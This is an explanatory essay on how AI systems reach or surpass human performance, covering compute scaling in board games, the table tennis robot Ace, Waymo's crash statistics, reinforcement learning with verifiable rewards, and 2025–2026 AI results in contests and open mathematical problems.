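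This contest also shows that the apparent waste of computing depends partly on the scale used to measure strength. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of another measure of strength, which works like a count of lottery tickets. If one player has 200 tickets and the other has 100, the first wins two thirds of the time. Having ten times as many tickets always adds 400 Elo points. In Hex, where ten times the computing adds 500 points, the number of tickets grows slightly faster than the computing does. In the historical chess data, it grows more slowly, by a factor of about four for each tenfold increase in computing.

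Whether more computing power is worth buying depends on the opponent. Fogelson and colleagues note that a cheap smartphone can already beat the world chess champion. A program that wins nearly every game against people has almost nothing to gain against them from more computing power, but the same increase can still decide a match against a rival program of similar strength.

The pattern holds in other games. Neumann and Gros found it in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). Zheng, Lyle and colleagues extended it to two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, by giving programs the same levels and counting the higher score as a win (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026). Ten times as much training computing added 241 rating points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. These figures are close to the one for chess, but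 probably by coincidence, since the ratings come from unrelated pools and the chess figure is for computing during play. In Craftax, the best network size did not always grow with available computing, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every task has such a regular law.

### Training or searching

Computing can go into training a program or into its search during play, and Jones measured the trade-off between them. On the 9×9 Hex board, a program with ten times as much training played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Suppose training takes T units of computing and search takes s units per game. Ten times the training adds 9T and saves 14/15 of s in every game, so it reduces total computing after about 9.6 × T/s games. Training longer is therefore more efficient when search over all the program's games would otherwise use more than about ten times as much computing as the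 original training. For a single match, extra search uses less computing than extra training.

Search does not keep adding the same number of points, however. For *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small AlphaZero-style network for two and a half days on eight GPUs, then tested it against Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
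|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points, much less than the gains fell. If each further tenfold increase in search added 137 points, gaining another 500 would take about 4,500 times as much. Some of the slowdown may come from draws, which pull scores toward 50% and made up 56 of the 100 games in the hardest match at the highest setting. At the two highest settings, the program also searched several lines at once, which saves time but can make the search less effective.

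Because of these diminishing returns, matching the same improvement in method can take very different amounts of extra computing. Stockfish 12, released in 2020, was the first official version to evaluate positions with a neural network, and it gained about 130 points over version 11, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). In a comment on Christiano's post, Hippke estimates that doubling the computing adds about 300 points to a very slow chess program, but only about 30 once the computing has already doubled about ten times. Gaining 130 points would therefore take about 1.35 times the computing for the slow program and about 20 times for the faster one.

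### What the split leaves out

None of these studies measures the work people put in. Grace notes that even when a chess program belongs to one person, it is unclear how many hours that person spent or how many of the ideas came from others. Robert Houdart, who wrote the leading program Houdini alone, credited two open-source programs for much of its strength. In 2021, Christiano was still offering $100 to $1,000 for a plausible estimate of what people had invested in developing chess programs.

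Failed ideas don't appear in the ratings either. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that the Stockfish project tests more than 10,000 possible changes a year on thousands of processor cores. Version 17 came out 14 months after version 16 and was about 46 points stronger, which works out to roughly 250 tests per point. The gain counts as better software, although finding it took a great deal of computing. A single good idea can achieve more. *Chessformer* describes a new network design that added over 100 points to Leela, another leading chess program, with a network of about the same size as before.

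Some methods also need fast hardware to be useful. A commenter on Christiano's post gives the example of KataGo, an open-source Go program. On one processor core, with almost no search, it plays at a strong amateur level that older programs could not reach even on large clusters of computers. The commenter credits new hardware for this gain, because the underlying methods were old and had only recently become practical. KataGo needs little computing power to play at this level, so the gain looks as if it came from better methods alone, but its network had to be trained first.

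Language models provide the best measurements of this effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much more computing the methods of 2012 would need to match those of 2023. The older methods would need about 3,360 times as much for a training run of the size typical of notable models in 2023, but only about 20 times as much for a run about a million times smaller. Most of the difference comes from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computing. The larger figure is extrapolated from experiments with small networks, so its exact size is uncertain.

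The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern design and differ only in the amount of computing. Every model in the series is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison there is no improvement. Compared with the older design, however, their efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year, so the increase in computing looks like progress in methods.

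## Why is it harder to surpass people in the physical world?

A programmer can build a perfect simulator of chess or Go from the rules alone, but nobody has such exact rules for how a spinning ball or a busy street behaves. Engineers have to approximate that behaviour in a simulator, and a robot that trains there also learns from the simulator's errors. Practising in the real world avoids those errors but takes far too long. A robot that played five-minute games of table tennis day and night would need about 47 years to play as many games as AlphaGo Zero did in three days.

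A chess position also stays the same while the program searches. A robot's cameras need time to register what has happened and its motors need time to respond, and objects may keep moving in the meantime. A table tennis ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 centimetres in the hundredth of a second that a fast vision system takes to locate it.

Driving adds a different problem, because the most serious failures are very rare. In the United States, about one person dies for every 92 million miles driven. A test car could go for years without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

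### Table tennis robots

Engineers have been building robots to play table tennis since 1983, when the University of Portsmouth drew up rules for a robot contest. According to *Application of Table Tennis Ball Trajectory and Rotation-Oriented Prediction Algorithm*, the contest table was half a metre wide, about a third of the normal width. In 1987, a robot arm at Bell Labs with its own vision system kept up exchanges of nearly 20 rounds with a person. Most later robots played cooperative rallies, in which the human tries to keep the ball in play. None got beyond amateur level in competition, according to Sony AI (2026), the research company that built the robot Ace.

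Spin is a large part of the difficulty in table tennis. It curves the ball's flight and changes the direction of its bounce off the table and the racket, so two balls that arrive along the same path may need different strokes. In skilled play, the ball can spin more than 160 times a second. Modified equipment that limited spin and speed often removed this problem from earlier tests.

Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* describes Ace, a robot arm with two sliding joints and six rotating ones. Of the twelve sensors around the court, nine are cameras that locate the ball 200 times a second, and three register only changes in brightness, which lets them measure spin. Together the sensors have a delay of 10.2 milliseconds. A neural network controls the arm and can adjust the swing a thousand times a second while the ball is in the air.

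The network learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which needs models of the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket. Each model combines equations from physics with a learned correction for the equations' errors. A two-degree error in the bounce model puts the ball 3.5 centimetres from its predicted position after one metre. Ace can correct for some of these errors because it keeps watching the ball, but an error in the racket model shows only after the ball has left the racket, when it is too late to correct the shot.

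Training can also magnify the effect of a simulator's errors, because it reinforces whatever scores well there, including shots that work only in the simulator. For example, Sony's team searched in simulation for fast, high-spin serves for Ace, then tried them on a real table and had to discard those that failed. At first, the simulator tossed the ball the same way every time. When the team varied the toss and kept only the serves that still worked, far fewer failed on the real table. Roboticists call this approach domain randomization.

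A Go program gets ever stronger opponents from self-play, but even an accurate simulator would not have given Ace the same. Ace's simulated rallies started from shots recorded in human games, so it practised against the kinds of shots that people had already played. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) explains that Ace therefore had to play stronger and stronger people to collect their shots. It had to lose to some professionals while collecting the shots it needed to prepare for that level of play.

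### From losing to professionals to beating them

In April 2025, Ace played two professionals and five elite players. The elite players had trained for more than ten years and still practised about 20 hours a week. *Nature* published the results a year later, and Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) summarises them. Ace beat three of the elite players and lost to both professionals, though it won a game against one of them. Against the elite players, it scored 16 points directly from its serves, while they scored eight from theirs. It returned more than three quarters of balls with spins up to about 72 turns a second, which is less than half the spin that skilled players can produce.

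Ace won its first match against a professional in December 2025 and lost to another the same month. Between February and April 2026, it played eight more professionals and won at least one match against seven of them.

Sony's team made many changes during that year. They doubled the size of the network that controls rallies, to about 4.5 million weights, and increased the network that judges its actions during training eightfold, to about 51.5 million. In the 2025 matches, Ace had switched between several networks to vary its play. After the changes, one network could play nine types of shot, aiming left, right or to the middle with any of three kinds of spin.

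Ace's developers added shots from the 2025 matches and from later games against professionals to the training data, and used measurements from these games to improve all three physics models. Because professionals gave Ace less time to react, they also rewarded it during training for moving early to where it would hit the ball.

The team also made mechanical changes. They removed more than four kilograms from the robot's base and fitted stronger motors to its first two joints, so that it could accelerate faster and put more spin on the ball. They also cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. At 20 metres per second, the ball travels three centimetres in the time saved. The team made all the changes together, so the match results can't show which helped most. But many of the changes required new data or new parts, so a larger computer alone would not have produced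 the same robot.

### How good is Ace?

The results from 2026 are more uneven than "seven professionals beaten" suggests.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% three weeks later | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
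| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

Ace did much better against the women than against the men. Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals in the team event, thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. She found it very consistent in rallies but expected a man with a better serve or more power to break through its defence. Sony AI's measurements partly support her. Ace hit the ball about as fast as these professionals but could not match their highest spin.

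Rankings did not predict the results well. Ono, the only opponent Ace never beat, had the lowest peak ranking of the eight. His style may have worked well against Ace, or Ace may have improved after playing him in early March. There are too few matches to tell. The matches were also only best of three games, which helps the weaker player. A player who wins 60% of games wins 65% of best-of-three matches but 71% of best-of-seven matches, the usual length in major singles events.

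All eight professionals were facing Ace for the first time. Hirano said she normally reads an opponent's emotions and guesses what they expect, but could not do this against a robot. Ace also stops before it hits the ball, which hides where the shot will go. People might learn to deal with both, as Kasparov learned to exploit Deep Blue's weaknesses during their first match. Shiomi, the only one of the eight with results from two dates, did worse the second time, but one player's second visit is weak evidence of what a champion could do after months of preparation.

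Ace plays at a professional level but is not yet superhuman in the strict sense. By June 2026, the highest-ranked player it had beaten was Kihara, then 26th in the world among women.

It also has advantages that no person has, such as sensors all around the court and an arm designed for this one sport. Humanoid robots are further behind. At a competition in Beijing in August 2026, humanoid robots from 12 teams played table tennis, relying entirely on ten external cameras for vision. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the main challenges were still seeing the ball, predicting its path in time and hitting it cleanly.

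### From the desert to robotaxis

In March 2004, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could complete a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best got stuck after just over seven miles. The next year, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The desert had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, and driverless vehicles took much longer to handle city streets.

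Google started its self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars are Level 4, which means they do all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as within a particular area. A Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere a person can, does not exist. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. By July 2026, anyone could order a ride in more than ten American cities, according to Waymo.

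Other companies stopped after a single crash, though one crash is almost no evidence of how often such crashes happen. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, recall that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that a car from the company Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Public confidence fell, and both programmes shut down.

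### How many miles would prove that a car is safer?

In 2016, the research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were at least as safe as people. Suppose that a car causes r deaths per mile on average and that the deaths are independent. The chance that nobody dies in n miles is then

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

For American drivers, r was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A car that is no safer than they are could still have a clean record by luck. To be 95% confident, the company needs a distance at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

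e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3.00/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the same distance in its account of the study. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive it. The cars would need to drive about 435 million miles if one person died along the way, and about 580 million if two people died.

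The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The objection is reasonable but makes little difference, because the distance rises only to about 290 million miles on the blog's figures.

Measuring an improvement takes far more driving when a self-driving car is only somewhat safer than human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths, and a car that was 20% safer would cause 43.6. Chance alone typically moves a count of 43.6 by about its square root, 6.6. The difference of 10.9 deaths is 1.65 times as large, which is just enough for 95% confidence. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes the same 5 billion miles from RAND, and criticises such models for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few deaths. This is less of a problem with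 about 40 deaths.

Injury rates can be compared much sooner. RAND counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, about 70 times the death rate. By the same formula, fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would show that a self-driving car injures people less often than human drivers do. Current studies therefore compare injuries, and whether self-driving cars cause fewer deaths remains an open question.

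The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. In early 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. Waymo may change the software many times in that period. It combines the results from all versions because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes to compare. The record is therefore an average of past versions and may not reflect the newest one.

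### Waymo and the average driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of who was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
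|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rates as exact. Waymo's mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. RAND's threshold applies only if there are no deaths, and the human death rate it uses includes rural roads and motorways, where Waymo did little or none of the driving counted here.

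The human figures come from police records and estimates of total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Waymo then makes three choices that strongly affect the comparison.

The comparison between Waymo and human drivers counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Most collisions involve two or more vehicles, so in 2022 American drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so if it were compared with the human crash rate, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

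When Waymo calculates how many injury crashes to expect from human drivers, it includes those that people don't report to the police, which make up 32% of the total according to a federal study. Without this adjustment, the expected number would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust its figures for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, although people probably fail to report some of those too.

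Waymo also adjusts for location, giving more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its cars drive most. Dense city centres have more crashes than suburbs, so a plain average for the whole county would make Waymo look worse than it is. The adjustment makes sense, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen.

### What independent researchers found

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, used a different method for their comparison. They started with the reports that companies must file with the federal government, for 2021 to 2024. These include many trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. They removed duplicates, incidents that were not crashes, and those on private land or under manual control, which left 736 crashes involving several companies'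 cars.

They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors that an ordinary car does not have. They found that 22% of the crashes might have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than for human drivers in the same areas and years. With only 64 crashes, chance variation gives an interval of about 59% to 75% for this reduction, and the judgments about what people would report add more uncertainty.

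IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's figure. This agreement is good evidence because IIHS neither adjusted for location nor estimated the number of unreported human crashes. The two disagree more about individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes overall, while Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries. The studies cover different years and types of crash, but part of the gap is probably because IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, including suburbs that are easier to drive in than the city centre. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than people's, but the sample was small.

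The evidence suggests that Waymo's cars don't avoid hitting others by braking so suddenly that other vehicles hit them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. If sudden braking were a serious problem, Waymo's cars should have been hit from behind more often than human drivers were.

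A more serious objection is that robotaxis often travel without a passenger, so the same collision has fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was hurt in 28% of crashes involving driverless cars, across all companies, compared with 66% for human drivers. When the driverless car had someone inside, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because trips with passengers may use different routes and happen at different times of day.

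This weakens comparisons based on injuries but does not overturn them. Waymo points out that its airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which airbags opened fell by as much as crashes with injuries. Injuries to people outside the car also fell. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

Jang also found that treating towing as a sign of a severe crash would overstate the severity of driverless crashes. In 791 crashes, only the driverless car was towed, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. The driverless cars were not necessarily more damaged, since companies tow them whenever they cannot resume driving by themselves.

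None of these studies is fully independent, because the companies write the crash descriptions and Waymo supplies its own mileage. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so no one can calculate their crash rates. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies wants credible data on claims before insurers price automated driving differently.

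### Safer than which drivers?

These studies compare Waymo with all the people who drive in its cities, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. On average, these people also drive older cars than Waymo's. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that used insurance claims to test whether the age of the cars matters. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

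A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder to make. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles drunk people drive without crashing, so there is no crash rate per mile for drunk or sober drivers. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the danger, but the model has no real-world crash record.

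The best drivers are even harder to identify. Waymo says its cars have driven the equivalent of more than 300 human lifetimes, at about 900,000 miles each. Human drivers in its cities have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. At that rate, even if all drivers were equally skilled, more than four in five would never have a serious crash. A clean record therefore doesn't show that a driver is better than average, and no world championship tests drivers on safety. Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate, but nobody has shown that they are safer than the best drivers.

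The evidence also covers a limited range of roads and weather. The IIHS study excludes freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The cities in Waymo's comparison get little snow.

### Simulating the crashes that matter

Because deaths are so rare, companies also test their software on simulated crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method provides evidence without waiting for more deaths, but it covers only crashes that people have caused, and a driverless car might cause new kinds.

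Random simulated traffic can reveal such failures if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that tries to reproduce ordinary traffic, including its rare dangerous moments. In about 6,000 test runs, the open-source driving software Autoware crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, more than 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for an average human driver. The test gave Autoware the exact position of everything around it, so mistakes in recognising objects did not cause the crashes. But the human rate is for real roads, and no people drove in the simulator. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between simulated and real traffic rather than from Autoware's faults, and only driving on real roads could separate the two.

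## Do general-purpose models now reach superhuman results with less effort?

Sony AI's robot plays only table tennis, and Waymo's software only drives. In mathematics and programming, however, laboratories now use one large language model instead of building a separate system for each task. They train it on text of every kind, then on problems whose answers a computer can check, and run it for a long time, often in many copies, on a single hard problem. In 2025 such models beat most or all of the entrants in the leading student contests. In 2026 they solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Each took the models days or weeks, but they relied on earlier general training, large computing budgets and a great deal of previous human work.

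### Training with verifiable rewards

In the first stage, pretraining, a network learns to imitate a very large collection of text by predicting the next token (a word or part of one). This teaches it enough mathematics to sometimes solve a moderately hard problem, and the next stage depends on that ability.

In that stage, the model learns from a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. For example, the model might be asked how many whole numbers divide 360. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, a divisor can contain zero to three 2s, zero to two 3s, and zero or one 5, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors.

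The model writes eight separate solutions. Suppose that two end with 24 and six end with something else, such as 12 from a solution that forgot the 5. A short program compares each final number with the stored answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each solution then gets a number called its advantage:

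advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

This comes to 1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training shifts the weights to make the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A limit on the size of the shift keeps one lucky batch from changing the model too much.

If the model then solves the problem half the time, the advantage of a right solution falls to 1. When all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on training, so the model needs problems that it sometimes solves. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a batch of eight contains a right answer less than 1% of the time. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because every game had a winner, but random text almost never contains a correct solution.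 Pretraining makes correct solutions common enough at the start for the model to learn from them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published this form of the method in 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that such training raised a pretrained model's score on the AIME, an American school contest, from about 16% to more than 70%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which a program can check instantly. The model's solutions grew much longer during training, and it began to recheck its own steps, although nobody had given it examples of either.

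The check in the example covers only the final number. If a solution lists the divisors of 360 in pairs but misses one pair and counts another twice, it still ends with 24, and training reinforces it. A proof checker avoids this problem because it checks every step.

The last stage is to spend a lot of computing on one problem. Suppose a single attempt has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63% with 10,000 attempts and 95% with 30,000. This helps only if there is a way to pick out the right attempt from thousands of wrong ones. In practice, laboratories run copies of the model as agents that use tools and exchange messages, so that one copy can build on what another has found.

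### Contests

Google DeepMind's 2024 entry for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, still needed special preparation. People translated the problems into Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a system trained much like AlphaZero searched for solutions, sometimes for up to three days. Together with a separate geometry program, the system scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. *Nature* published the work in November 2025, according to the timeline of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

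A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit. They and their successors had these results in 2025:

| Contest in 2025 | Machine's result | Human results |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad, July | OpenAI and Google DeepMind: 35 points out of 42 each | 35 was the gold-medal threshold; five students scored 42 |
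| AtCoder World Tour Finals (heuristic programming), July | OpenAI: second place | Przemysław Dębiak of Poland won |
| Informatics Olympiad, August | OpenAI: 533 points out of 600 | Five of 330 students scored higher |
| ICPC World Finals (university programming), September | OpenAI: 12 problems out of 12; Google DeepMind: 10 | The best of 139 teams solved 11 |

Only OpenAI's system at the ICPC beat every human entrant. Each team there had three students sharing a computer, so even this shows only that the system beat the best university teams under contest conditions. Of the four contests, the AtCoder final had the strongest human specialists, and one of them won.

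The Informatics Olympiad allows a fairly direct comparison between special preparation and general training. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's entry for the 2024 contest, a model with extra training in programming and a hand-designed procedure for choosing which of its many programs to submit. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. OpenAI's later model o3 scored 396 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal, with the same limit on submissions but without the special procedure. Since o3 was tested after the contest, its score is weaker evidence than a live result, but results from the 2025 contest also favored general training.

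Some special preparation remained. Google DeepMind gave its 2025 Mathematical Olympiad model a collection of good solutions to learn from and some general advice on how to approach such problems.

### The ARC tests

François Chollet designed the ARC tests to resist preparation of this kind. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal.

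| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

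ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified Astra's scores. The figure for Fable comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, so a score of 100% would only match human performance. Astra's score depended heavily on the setup, the software through which a model sees the game and makes its moves. It scored almost 30 points higher with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models than with the standard one, where it came behind Fable. The cost of a score can also vary widely, and o3's best result on the first ARC test cost at least thousands of dollars per puzzle.

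### Navier–Stokes

Unlike contest problems, which a good student is expected to solve in an hour or two, open problems have no known solution. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the start of a series of AI results on open problems to May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

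The best known of the September results concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

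OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how its agents found a blowup. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and gave the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. They also included some easier questions, one of which was the corresponding problem for fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations). About 100 agents worked on that problem for some 50 hours and found a blowup with no outside force.

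The staff had not expected this. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and replaced the model with a further trained version when one became available. They told the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

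The agents on this problem produced about 130 billion tokens, as much text as a million books. Ten thousand agents worked over 88 hours, which would total 880,000 hours, or about a century, if all of them had run the whole time. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) estimates that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes' share would be about $6.5 million. The internal model's real cost is unknown.

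The proof concerns the version with an outside force, f, so one can work backward by choosing a flow that blows up, putting it into the equation and letting f be whatever balances the two sides. This is difficult because f has to stay smooth while the other terms grow without limit, so those terms must cancel almost exactly. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up.

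Most specialists cared more about a fluid with no outside force. The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force, but many experts regarded this as a loophole, according to Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Howlett also reports that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could never work without the force. Diego Córdoba, who had studied the forced version for years with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, replied that every known fluid is under some force.

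Ten weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof for the version without a force. The proof was produced with heavy use of AI and checked in Lean. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the proof follows a route specialists had expected to work. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it.

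### Two problems in computer science

In early November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem means that, for most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

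Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had already shown that the limit on quantum computers would follow if every low-degree polynomial whose values stay between 0 and 1, and vary enough, has at least one variable with a large influence on the result. The AI had to prove that statement about polynomials. Lean accepted the proof, and Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also gone through and understood it.

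The minimum spanning tree problem is much easier to state: given a network of towns and the cost of each possible road, find the cheapest set of roads that connects every town. Computer scientists wanted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the number of roads. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan reached that speed with a method that makes random choices. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method without random choices that was provably as fast as any could be, but nobody could work out how fast that was.

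Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution on 23 November 2026. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Astra was publicly available, so the result did not require a secret model or a large company, but it did require three people who could tell whether the argument was right.

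### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day as the Navier–Stokes proof without a force, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859. The hypothesis specifies where the zeros of a particular function lie. It implies that the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which applies to a wider family of functions.

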